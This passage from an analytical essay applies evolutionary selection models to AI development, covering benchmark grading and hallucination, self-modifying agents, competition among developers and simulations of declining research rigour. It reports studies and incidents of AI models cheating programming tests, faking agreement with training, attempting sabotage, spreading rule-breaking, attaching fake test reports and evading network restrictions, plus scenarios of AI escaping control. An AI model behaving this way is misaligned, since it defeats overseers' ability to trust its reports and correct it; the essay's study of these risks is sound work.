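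Changes to shared parameters could explain the rest. If audiences like vivid detail, a model may learn to supply more of it, including details it wasn't given. One product description didn't specify a watch case's material, and the trained model called it silicone. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. It is hard to see how the falsehood, rather than the detail, helped the pitch or the post. In Sober's terms, there may have been selection *for* detail and only selection *of* falsehood.

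El and Zou's experiments do not settle this, because they compare the fine-tuned models only with the model before fine-tuning. Training a model on posts picked at random from each pair would show how much fine-tuning by itself changes accuracy. To measure directly how much accuracy disadvantages a message, they would also need pairs of messages that differ only in whether a claim is true.

### Admitting uncertainty

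Saying "I don't know" is a costly behaviour for language models on many tests, because these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that has a probability *p* of being right gains *p* points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and a model can answer 800 correctly and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the rest. It scores 800 if it answers "I don't know" to the rest and 850 on average if it guesses, so honesty lowers its expected score by a fraction *c* of about 0.059. If a process copied models in proportion to these scores, the share that abstain would fall from 50 to 1 per cent in about 76 rounds.

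Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading keeps confident falsehoods common but does not create them. In their account, falsehoods first arise when a model learns to imitate text and cannot distinguish some incorrect statements from facts. Later training and evaluation then favour models that guess, because guessing improves their test scores.

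*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale (2025)* lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. It also describes a second pressure against hedging, which comes from the people who rate answers for training. They often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, so the reward model trained on their ratings may penalise hedging even where nobody grades for correctness.

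The same grading applies in reinforcement learning. Suppose that under Group Relative Policy Optimization a network attempts a question eight times, abstaining in four attempts and guessing in four, with one guess right. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the correct guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other attempts gets −0.38. Training therefore discourages an honest "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. If none of the guesses is right, all eight rewards are equal and the attempts have no effect. Abstention can therefore survive on questions that the network never answers correctly, unless training on other questions makes it guess on these too.

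A penalty for errors can remove the cost. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50 per cent, three for 75 per cent and nine for 90 per cent. With a penalty of one point in the example, guessing on the 200 uncertain questions gains 50 points and loses 150, so the model that guesses now averages 700, compared with 800 for the one that abstains.

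The rule works as intended only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 95 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time still answers at a threshold of 90 per cent, and loses three points per question on average. Selection on the penalised score would favour better-calibrated models, but someone who only states the threshold in the instructions cannot rely on that selection.

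In 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, alongside the hallucination paper. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs one point | −4 | −51 |

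Under right-or-wrong grading, the older o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model despite making nearly three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. The newer model's abstention is a costly behaviour under the usual grading, but it persisted in a released product. Developers can choose which model to release using criteria other than its score on a public test. The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain, so the comparison illustrates the effect of scoring but cannot show what made the newer one more cautious.

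Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing tests are scored, and think that adding tests for hallucination would not be enough. The argument about measurement supports them, because if developers consult a new test but do not optimise for it, guessing still raises scores just as much on the tests that dominate the rankings.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents keep changing after their developers finish training them, by storing notes, writing tools for later use or training on their own results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) examined four such routes: changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. They found that safety declined even in agents built on leading models of the time. Agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and some introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools.

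These routes do not all involve selection. An agent whose notes record that a shortcut worked may take it again, which resembles reinforcement, although the network's parameters never change. A flaw in a tool that the agent keeps using is closer to a copying error. It spreads because the tool is useful, even if the flaw itself brings no benefit.

Han and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested the same two models as El and Zou in settings where breaking a rule brought a higher reward. In one kind of test, a single agent repeatedly experienced that reward. In the other, agents could see that rule-breaking had worked for other agents. In both, agents that had started out following the rules moved towards breaking them, and successful violations spread quickly in groups. Earlier training to follow the rules gave only fragile protection.

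These tests were designed to put agents that obeyed the rule at a disadvantage, as in the coding example. Within a single agent, obedience declined because the agent learned from experience. Within groups, rule-breaking spread by imitation, a form of selection among behaviours that does not require copying or deleting any agent. The tests show how fast these models can abandon a rule when breaking it reliably gives an advantage, but not how often real tasks reward violations.

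MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a case in which the loss of a costly behaviour also affected behaviour the reward did not cover. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from the AI company Anthropic where this cheating worked. The costly behaviour was solving the problem properly, but any attempt that passed the tests earned the reward, and the model learned to cheat.

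The model also began to cooperate with malicious requests, to pretend to agree with its training and to attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent. The coding environments did not reward these behaviours, so selection for higher scores cannot explain them directly. They came from how the model generalised, which is possible because behaviours that share parameters are coupled.

The effect of rewording the training instructions supports this explanation. When the instructions presented cheating on the tests as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The reward for cheating was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from what else the network learned alongside cheating.

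Standard safety training with chat prompts also had a limited effect. Afterwards, the model behaved well in tests that looked like chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Ofria's first test had failed similarly, because it penalised fast replication only in a situation that the organisms could distinguish from the rest. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

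## Competition among AI developers as a case of selection

In most of these experiments, a researcher chose what to reward. No single person makes that choice in the AI market. Companies release models, customers pick among them, and developers build later versions from the ones that did well. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that this competition will tend to favour AI agents with little regard for people.

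### The argument

Hendrycks's reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. AI systems vary, later ones inherit traits from earlier ones, and some spread more than others.
2. Competition between companies and between countries makes this selection strong compared with deliberate design.
3. Restraint and regard for humans make a system less competitive.

If all three conditions hold, AI agents show less restraint and less regard for humans, and the most influential ones end up selfish. Hendrycks thinks this is likely but not certain, because worldwide coordination could weaken the competition. He thinks careful developers are not enough to prevent it, because others will build less considerate systems that outcompete theirs.

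He illustrates the third premise with the rules that companies give their agents. One company tells its agents never to break the law, while another tells its agents to risk breaking it when the fine would be smaller than the profit. The second company's agents can do everything the first company's can, and can occasionally make more profit by breaking the law.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. This broad definition covers an agent that deceives its owner to stay switched on, but often also one that does a job so well that a person loses theirs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, even includes AIs that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable systems, because this reduces human control. Markets favour automation that saves money, but that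 is not evidence that they favour agents that resist their owners.

### How strong is the selection?

Few critics dispute the first premise. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) agrees that companies offer different models, that these models form lines of descent, and that the market eliminates unsuccessful ones. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse successful architectures, data and training environments.

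But a population can meet Darwin's conditions and still change very little through selection. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich use Godfrey-Smith's framework of Darwinian spaces to sort cases by features such as how faithful the copying is and how smoothly fitness changes with small modifications. Computer viruses are a marginal case. The most infectious ones spread, but programmers often design them and many never mutate. AI models are also far from the standard biological case. A developer can keep the architecture of a model that checks its work and train the next version not to check. In the Price equation, that change belongs to the transmission term.

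Hendrycks expects selection on AIs to be fast, because many AI generations could fit into minutes and millions into a human lifetime. The speed depends on what counts as a round of selection. A behaviour that lowers an agent's relative fitness by 5 per cent falls from 50 to 1 per cent of the population in about 90 rounds. That takes three months if agents are copied nightly, but 30 years if each round is the release of a new model and there are three releases a year.

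Chance also has more influence when there are few competitors. By Felsenstein's rule of thumb, a selective disadvantage of 0.05 starts to outweigh chance only with about ten competitors, and an industry may have fewer leading developers than that. Even millions of copies of a company's model count as one competitor if the company replaces them all at once. Small differences in restraint among a handful of developers could therefore matter less than luck, though a large difference, such as a year's delay, could still be decisive.

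Hendrycks cites the history of AI methods as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and large language models acquire abilities that their developers did not plan or foresee. At each step, performance improved and people understood less about how the system worked.

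This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance. The newer methods were vastly better at the tasks, so the history doesn't show that developers would have done the same for a small gain. It also doesn't separate selection from design, because researchers read about methods that worked and deliberately adopted them.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI systems undergo selection but deny that this kind of selection tends to produce selfishness. They compare it to domestication. Dog breeding meets all of Darwin's conditions for selection, yet most dogs are friendly because breeders do not let aggressive ones reproduce. Human control over reproduction defines domestication. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates.

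AI systems are still domesticated in the sense that developers, customers and regulators decide which models continue, and they mostly want helpful and harmless ones. When a chatbot encourages suicide, its developer hurries to change it.

Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that people can select only on "external and visible characters", which shows a weakness in the comparison. Breeders of flat-faced dogs wanted the face and also got breathing problems. A developer who selects for agents that seem honest will likewise get whatever makes them seem honest, which may not be honesty.

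Boudry argues that competition between companies need not make their products dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to legal settlements that helped bankrupt the airline, Pan Am. Nuclear power also became safer, mainly because the public feared radiation and governments regulated the industry heavily.

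These examples show that competition and safety are compatible when a company loses money from its safety failures. A plane crash is public, investigators can usually find the cause, and the victims include the airline's customers. If an AI agent harms people who aren't its developer's customers, or nobody can trace the harm to the agent, the developer may lose nothing. Customers alone may not make safety profitable in these cases, but courts and regulators can, as they did for airlines and power stations.

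Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". Boudry argues that no country, however hostile, wants an AI that turns on its makers, which is a good reason to expect selection for obedience. But an agent that breaks the law for its owner's profit is obedient, and Hendrycks counts it as selfish because it harms others. Domesticating AI therefore protects its owners, but it protects other people only as far as the owners care about them or are forced to consider them.

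Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could become a grave danger, but only if they "go feral", which means reproducing autonomously and competing without human supervision. To do this, an agent would have to escape from a company's computers, obtain computing power and make copies of itself, and the copies would have to differ in ways that affected how well they spread.

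According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) draw a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. They add that evolvable AI might become dangerous long before it exceeds human intelligence. This is plausible because viruses and bacteria evade medicines without any intelligence.

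Boudry rejects Hendrycks's conclusion, but he takes the argument that evolution could produce dangerous AI more seriously than the better-known argument from instrumental convergence, which claims that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to preserve itself and gain power. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he describes selection as a proven source of selfish creatures that works in software as well as in organisms, whereas instrumental convergence depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

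### Would people copy ruthless agents?

The economist Tyler Cowen disputed the third premise in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that, at least in the early days, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them. He allowed that some people might choose ruthless ones, but said he does not look for ruthless employees or assistants. One of Hendrycks's own examples supports Cowen. Internet Explorer lost its users partly because of its reputation as slow, unstable and insecure, so competition favoured a safer browser.

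Suppose some customers can tell whether a coding agent checks its work, and pay 20 per cent more if it does. If these customers place a share *v* of all orders, a checking agent's fitness is 0.95 × (1 + 0.2*v*), compared with 1 for an agent that doesn't check. Checking spreads if *v* is above about 26 per cent, so these customers don't need to place most of the orders.

Another agent might skip the check but attach a convincing test report. If customers can't distinguish its report from a genuine one, it earns the higher price without losing any time, and the honest checkers are again at a 5 per cent disadvantage. Hendrycks similarly notes that merely *appearing* useful also helps an AI spread. For instance, people who reward answers they believe to be true will reward falsehoods that match their own mistakes.

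Cowen's second suggestion is that people can make contracts with AIs, as employers do with staff whose effort they cannot fully observe. If an agent is indifferent to risk, a contract can in principle make it bear all the consequences of its work, so that it does exactly what the employer wants. An agent that dislikes risk will work somewhat less, but usually still a fair amount. People stop investing in an agent that does nothing useful.

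Such a contract requires an outcome the employer can observe and something the agent can lose. Faults in the coding agents' work may appear months later, after the process has made many copies of the agents that caused them. The company could withhold part of each agent's score until then, but it would also have to delay some of the copying.

Hendrycks replies that such hopes depend on humans having something to offer. He expects AIs to cooperate with people while both gain from it and to stop when they no longer need people, much as humans rarely cooperate with ravens. Cowen limits both of his suggestions to "at least for a while", so he and Hendrycks disagree less about the near future than about what follows.

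Hendrycks also dismisses kin selection, arguing that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. He states Hamilton's rule backwards: helping spreads when the ratio of cost to benefit is smaller than relatedness. More importantly, targeted help from people can replace kinship, as in Lo and Zhao's coevolution model.

### Models of a race

Cowen mainly wanted a formal model. Evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, he wrote, but Hendrycks had based his estimate of a more than 80 per cent probability of doom on a verbal argument.

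*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by Han, Pereira and colleagues, models a race between AI developers who can either take safety precautions or skip them to work faster, at the risk of a disaster that destroys their gains. Developers tend to imitate strategies that earn more, so those strategies become more common.

A simplified version with two developers shows how a dilemma arises. Developers who skip precautions finish 1.5 times as fast, and whoever finishes first wins the prize. Races recur, so faster work also brings prizes more often. If both developers take precautions, each earns an average of 0.5. If only one skips them, it earns 1.5 × (1 − risk) and the other earns nothing. If both skip them, each earns half of 1.5 × (1 − risk).

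If the risk is above 33 per cent, both developers do better when both take precautions than when both skip them. But a developer that is equally likely to face a rival that takes precautions or one that skips them earns an average of 0.25 by taking precautions and 1.125 × (1 − risk) by skipping them. Skipping therefore earns more unless the risk exceeds 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, imitation favours skipping precautions even though both developers would benefit if both took them.

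This calculation includes only the developers' own gains. If a disaster also harms outsiders, precautions become worthwhile for society at a risk below 33 per cent, but the figure of 78 per cent does not change. The range of risks in which competition gives the wrong result therefore widens.

In Han and colleagues' model of the race to develop AI, developers who ignore safety win if the race can be won soon, leaving society worse off. If winning takes much longer, more risk-taking would improve welfare under some conditions, so uniform regulation could do harm. The model covers how developers behave, but not what kind of AI the race produces.

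### Systems that design their successors

Harris's model comes closer to what Cowen asked for, because in it people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, though they do not control what those descendants are like. A dog breeder can expect puppies to resemble their parents, but a program may design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it.

Rewarding the best current programs may therefore fail. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but its successors all have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its successors have a fitness of 1.5. After ten rounds the first lineage is 3 times its original size and the second about 58 times. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor per round its *lineage exponent*. A program's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the program's own. When all the exponents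 exist, any branch whose exponent is below the original program's eventually becomes a negligible share of the population.

Fisher's theorem does not guarantee that average fitness rises here, because copying is far from faithful. Harris proves that average fitness rises to the highest reachable level under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed probability, *η*, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies.

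Locking works because it protects good designs from bad successors. Suppose *η* is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2. The unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locked lines in every round, so their number can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per round. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 grows faster, and after 100 rounds its size relative to theirs has increased by a factor of more than 200. Better locked lines then displace worse ones. Almost the whole population ends up locked, so very few programs are still redesigning themselves.

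Average fitness can keep fluctuating even if each program has a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, because the successor's own offspring may be worse. If fitness has no upper limit, relapses can happen even with locking. A new program can be so successful that its offspring vastly outnumber all earlier programs, and with *η* at 0.1, nearly 90 per cent of those offspring may be useless.

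High fitness is good for people only if it goes with usefulness. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate them. If programs inherit the two parts independently, and both conditions for convergence hold, selection drives both parts to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 2, a fully capable honest program has a fitness of 10 and an equally capable deceptive one has 12. Honesty then lowers fitness by one sixth, and locked honest programs fall from 99 to 1 per cent of the population in about 50 rounds.

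Harris's result depends heavily on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. If a program had to divide a fixed effort between them, and effort spent on capability earned five times as much, selection would remove deception. The result applies when deceiving people takes little away from real work, as with the fake test report.

Harris's model gives an uncomfortable answer to Cowen. In the model, people do copy the programs that please them, and deception spreads for that reason. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the advantage of deceiving human evaluators. Programs could still exploit flaws in the tests, as GenProg did when it returned an empty list. The model leaves out communication between programs, competition in which they respond to each other, and changes in human behaviour.

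### Directed change is faster, in either direction

The second premise compares selection with design, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) provides a way to compare their speeds. A population has to adjust when the probability that one of two actions succeeds rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One agent in 10,000 already behaves optimally for the new conditions. Lo and Zhao measure how many generations it takes for the growth the population loses by behaving wrongly to fall by 99 per cent from its initial level.

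| Mechanism | How behaviour changes | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The well-adapted agents outgrow the rest | about 145 |
| Lamarckian | Agents also learn and pass on what they learn | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Agents also generate a variant of themselves each generation before learning | 6.2 |

The numbers depend on the chosen learning rate and on how rare the well-adapted agents are at first, but modern AI development is much closer to the table's lower rows than to its first. If engineers, or the systems themselves, can change a behaviour within a few generations, blind selection has little time to act on it, which counts against the second premise.

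However, fast change takes agents towards whatever behaviour the evaluator favours. Lo and Zhao show that if the evaluator favours the wrong behaviour, further search only brings the agents to it sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the mistake if some agents with the right behaviour remain, but this may take a long time. If the evaluator aimed at 0.5 instead of 0.6, the well-adapted agents would have a growth advantage of only about 2 per cent and would need roughly 450 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

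Design can have more influence than selection without making the outcome safer. Competition may still affect the outcome by influencing what developers choose to measure and reward.

### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing powerful models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

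This is what Hendrycks would predict if competition puts restrained companies at a disadvantage. But it was not selection among companies, because no company without a pledge displaced one that had it. If two of six equal-sized developers have pledged to pause and one of the two withdraws its pledge, the share with a pledge falls from a third to a sixth, and the whole change falls under the transmission term of the Price equation.

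This case most closely fits foresight, one of the four ways a check can disappear. A condition about competitors' progress makes sense only for a company that expects to fall behind if it pauses. Companies do not always publish their real reasons, and Anthropic's leaders may also have learned from earlier losses, which would be closer to reinforcement. Either way, the company changed its own conduct rather than being driven out of the market.

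The difference affects what could restore the pledge. A company that gives up a precaution because of its rivals may resume it if they adopt it too, since a burden they all share leaves their relative positions unchanged. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress and committed his company to admitting outside evaluators regardless of what others did. ANI's report on the proposal (September 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as agreeing and promising to match that commitment. Under blind selection, such promises would have no effect until they changed what companies gained or lost.

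OpenAI's decision to pause training in September seems at first to contradict the argument. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the company stopped a training run after an agent evaded its network restrictions on 20 September. It then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

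Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

One company's pause does not refute a claim about long-run shares, just as one agent that still checks its code does not show that checking will last. The pause may not have been costly on balance, because a model that exceeds its authority could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Caution would then have been good business, as Boudry says it is for airlines. Testing Hendrycks's third premise would require following many such decisions to see whether the cautious companies later lost customers, staff or computing power to the others.

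If the population consists of models instead of companies, OpenAI acted as a breeder when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, withholding wide release from a model with an unwanted trait. Whether this reduces the trait in later models depends on what they inherit from Astra, and on whether the tests detect the trait itself or only how a model behaves when tested. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that lowered their emissions during official tests but not on the road.

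## What a simple population model can and cannot show

Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, in which honest researchers' methods deteriorate, is the kind of formal model Cowen wanted. Other researchers have since rebuilt it, changed its assumptions and in one case reversed its result, so it is a useful case for judging how much such a model can establish.

### A hundred honest laboratories

The model contains 100 laboratories, each with a level of *effort*, *e*, between 1 and 100. Effort stands for everything a lab does to avoid false findings, and it takes time. In each time step, a lab starts a new study with probability

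*h* = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ *e*

A lab with an effort of 1 starts a study in every step, and one with an effort of 100 does so in 60 per cent of steps.

Each study tests a hypothesis that has a 10 per cent chance of being true, called the base rate. If the hypothesis is true, the result is positive with probability *W*, the lab's power. If it is false, the result is still positive with probability

*α* = *W* ÷ (1 + (1 − *W*) × *e*)

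which is the lab's false-positive rate. Labs can publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each publication earns a point.

In this simulation, labs earn points for publications, and effort is the costly behaviour. After every step, the simulation draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest, then draws ten again and opens a copy of the one with the most points. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, with a 1 in 100 chance that its effort shifts by about one unit. No lab cheats or changes its methods during its lifetime.

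The table applies the formulas to labs with a power of 0.8.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies started per step | 0.625 | 0.765 | 1 |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Chance that a study is positive | 12.5% | 26% | 68% |
| Publishable results per step | 0.078 | 0.199 | 0.68 |
| Share of publications that are false | 36% | 69% | 88% |

A lab with an effort of 15 publishes about 2.5 times as much as one with an effort of 75. Faster work accounts for a factor of 1.22, and false positives, which earn as many points as true findings, account for the remaining factor of 2.08. Relative to the less careful lab, an effort of 75 has a cost *c* of 61 per cent.

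No lab in the model makes that jump in one step. A lab with an effort of 74 publishes only 0.6 per cent more than one with 75, which is about a twentieth of a paper over a typical lifetime of 100 steps. Luck alone can change a lab's total by two or three papers. Effort still declined because the simulations ran for a million steps, enough to replace the whole population 10,000 times.

In an earlier run, Smaldino and McElreath held effort constant and let power change. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100 per cent, so labs declared every hypothesis true. The researchers considered this unrealistic because reviewers can check at least the statistical part of power. They therefore fixed power at 0.8 in the runs where effort could change.

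They then added replication, in which a lab repeats a published study. A lab earned half a point for publishing a replication. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 points, as much as it could earn from a hundred publications. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum.

The copying rule explains why such a harsh penalty failed. In a simpler simulation without copying, half the labs were careful, with an effort of 75, and half were careless, with an effort of 15. When replication was common, the careful labs could score higher on average, but the highest scores still went to careless labs that had escaped a failed replication.

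Suppose that four in five careless labs lose 100 points once in their lifetime and no careful lab does. Careless labs then average about −60 points and careful ones about 8. In a draw of five careless and five careful labs, there is still a 67 per cent chance that at least one careless lab has avoided the loss. Such a lab has about 20 points and is usually the highest scorer, so the simulation copies it. A rule that compared the averages of the two types would favour the careful labs.

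### An error that left the conclusion standing

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a version of the model rebuilt from its published description. The programmer used a different language and did not look at the original code until after finishing the first version. Smaldino and McElreath joined only later, to discuss the results. The new version reproduced four of the five main results, two of them to within 1 per cent of the original final values.

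The exception was a run in which labs could inherit different rates of replication. A coding error made every lab replicate at the initial 1 per cent, whatever rate it had inherited, so the inherited rate had no effect on a lab's points and selection could not act on it. The average inherited rate still rose from 1 per cent to about 8, because it could not go below zero, which cut short many random decreases but hardly any increases. Smaldino and McElreath had attributed the rise to weak selection, reasoning that a lab could always publish a replication, but in the Price equation it belongs to the transmission term.

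With the error corrected, the replication rate climbs to nearly 100 per cent by about step 730,000 and then falls again. A replication always earns half a point, while a study of a new hypothesis at an effort of 75 has only a 12.5 per cent chance of earning one point. Testing new hypotheses earns more points on average once more than half the results are positive. According to the formulas, this happens when effort drops below about 3.6, ignoring the points a lab gains or loses when others replicate its work.

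Effort still collapses in the end, so the original conclusion stands, but part of the explanation was wrong. Effort declines at first *because* labs replicate, since a careless lab completes more replications. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have found the mistake.

### An assumption that reverses the result

In the original model, effort never helps a lab to publish. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, changed this by letting labs put effort into theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. The chance that a hypothesis is true becomes

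(*b*₀ + *b*₁ × (*e* − 1)) ÷ *e*

where *b*₀ is the chance without effort and *b*₁ is the most that effort can achieve. In their main simulation these were 1 and 25 per cent. Effort rose, and false positives stayed close to the lowest rate the available methods allowed.

Effort collapsed as before when every lab's hypotheses had a 25 per cent chance of being true, regardless of its effort. Good hypotheses alone therefore do not sustain careful work. Effort persists when a lab that reduces it slightly picks worse hypotheses and so publishes less.

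This protection keeps a population of careful labs stable only as long as new labs differ slightly from their parents. With methods that can reduce false positives to 4 per cent, and assuming that caution never hides a true effect, the formulas give 0.21 publications per step at an effort of 7 and 0.19 at an effort of 2. At an effort of 1, a lab calls every hypothesis true and publishes one paper per step, so a careful lab that dropped all its effort at once would publish nearly five times as much as the rest. Stewart and Plotkin find that the careless outcome always remains possible.

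Their results on replication are also mixed. In one simulation, a replication rate of 10 per cent, combined with theory, made the difference between careless and careful science. In other settings, high rates of replication made careful populations careless again.

### Reforms that reduce the cost

In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) asked whether journals and funders could protect rigour while universities continue to hire by publication count. In their version of the model, false-positive rates vary between labs, and labs need grants to do studies. The model's formulas show how much each publishing reform reduces the disadvantage of being rigorous.

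| Publishing rule | Papers per study, false-positive rate 5% | Papers per study, false-positive rate 20% | Cost of rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results only | 0.125 | 0.260 | 52% |
| Positive results only, reviewers block 90% of errors | 0.085 | 0.098 | 14% |
| All positive and half of negative results | 0.563 | 0.630 | 11% |
| All positive and 90% of negative results | 0.913 | 0.926 | 1.5% |
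| All results | 1 | 1 | 0% |

In the simulations, publishing negative results helped only when labs could publish them nearly as easily as positive ones. Peer review improved the labs' own methods only when it was nearly perfect. Good but imperfect review improved the published literature, but the labs' methods stayed poor.

Awarding grants by lottery slowed the decline in rigour but did not prevent it, since a lottery gives careful labs no advantage. Favouring rigorous labs directly worked much better. When grants were small, giving even a modest proportion of them to the most rigorous labs kept false findings rare. A lottery that excluded only labs with false-positive rates above 30 per cent often cut the share of false findings by 60 per cent compared with a pure lottery. Very large grants weakened these effects, because a lab that won one early could publish for a long time without another.

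These results are probably optimistic, because this version of the model leaves out the time that rigour takes. In the 2016 model, which includes it, a lab with an effort of 75 would publish 18 per cent less than one with an effort of 15, even if both could publish every result. Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that including this time would probably make the reforms less effective.

Copying labs in proportion to their publications, instead of copying the best of ten, gave similar results. But this version has no penalty for failed replications, so it does not show whether proportional copying would have made that penalty work in the 2016 model.

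### How possibly and how actually

Philosophers of science distinguish *how-possibly* explanations, which describe a process that could have produced an outcome, from *how-actually* explanations, which identify the process that did. The 2016 model is a how-possibly explanation of poor research methods. It shows that methods can deteriorate even if no researcher cheats or cuts corners on purpose. Smaldino and McElreath point out that the model could have counted against their argument, because an explanation that fails even in theory cannot be correct.

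They go too far when they write that existing incentives will "necessarily" degrade research if nothing changes. In Stewart and Plotkin's model, labs also compete for publications, yet their methods can improve. The 2016 result depends on the assumption that effort never brings a net benefit, which became obvious once someone wrote a version without it. Two of the main uses of a formal model are finding such assumptions and, as in the two-type model, calculating how fast a behaviour disappears given the size of its disadvantage.

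The cost has to be measured. The 61 per cent figure assumes a base rate of 10 per cent, and Smaldino and McElreath say that nobody can currently calculate the true rate. The cost would be 31 per cent at a base rate of 50 per cent, and 20 per cent at a base rate of 90 per cent. Developers likewise have to measure the cost of a check in their own training run.

A model also cannot show which variants exist, because the modeller supplies them. Labs in these simulations change their effort by small amounts, but in AI training, engineers and agents can propose large changes, including some the modeller never thought of. For example, a model that contains only agents that check their work and agents that don't cannot predict the spread of agents that write convincing test reports without running any tests.

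A simple population model also cannot show that traits change independently. Smaldino and McElreath let effort fall while power stays the same, and concede that on one reading this independence is a "narrative convenience". Stewart and Plotkin linked effort to the quality of hypotheses and got the opposite outcome. In a neural network, behaviours share parameters, so a developer has to find out by experiment which of them change together.

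The model also assumes the absence of intent. The simulated researchers are honest because the program does not include dishonesty. Smaldino and McElreath think some real researchers probably do choose poor methods strategically. A population of language models could also lose its checks at exactly the predicted rate even if some of the agents were deliberately pursuing a higher score.

### When several models agree

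The biologist Richard Levins argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. The two-type model gives up realism. It ignores nearly all the details of bacteria and coding agents so that one equation can cover both and give exact numbers.

Levins's remedy was to study the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He called a result *robust* if the models agreed on it, because it then probably does not depend on any one simplification. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." As an example, he used three models to show that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a wider range of conditions. Only one of the models specified how genes work.

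He contrasted this with the claim that faster-reproducing species have smaller average populations. A standard growth equation implies this claim, but adding a term for predators can reverse it. If a habitat can hold 1,000 animals and predators remove them at a rate of 0.1, a species with a growth rate of 0.2 settles at 500 animals and one with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 800.

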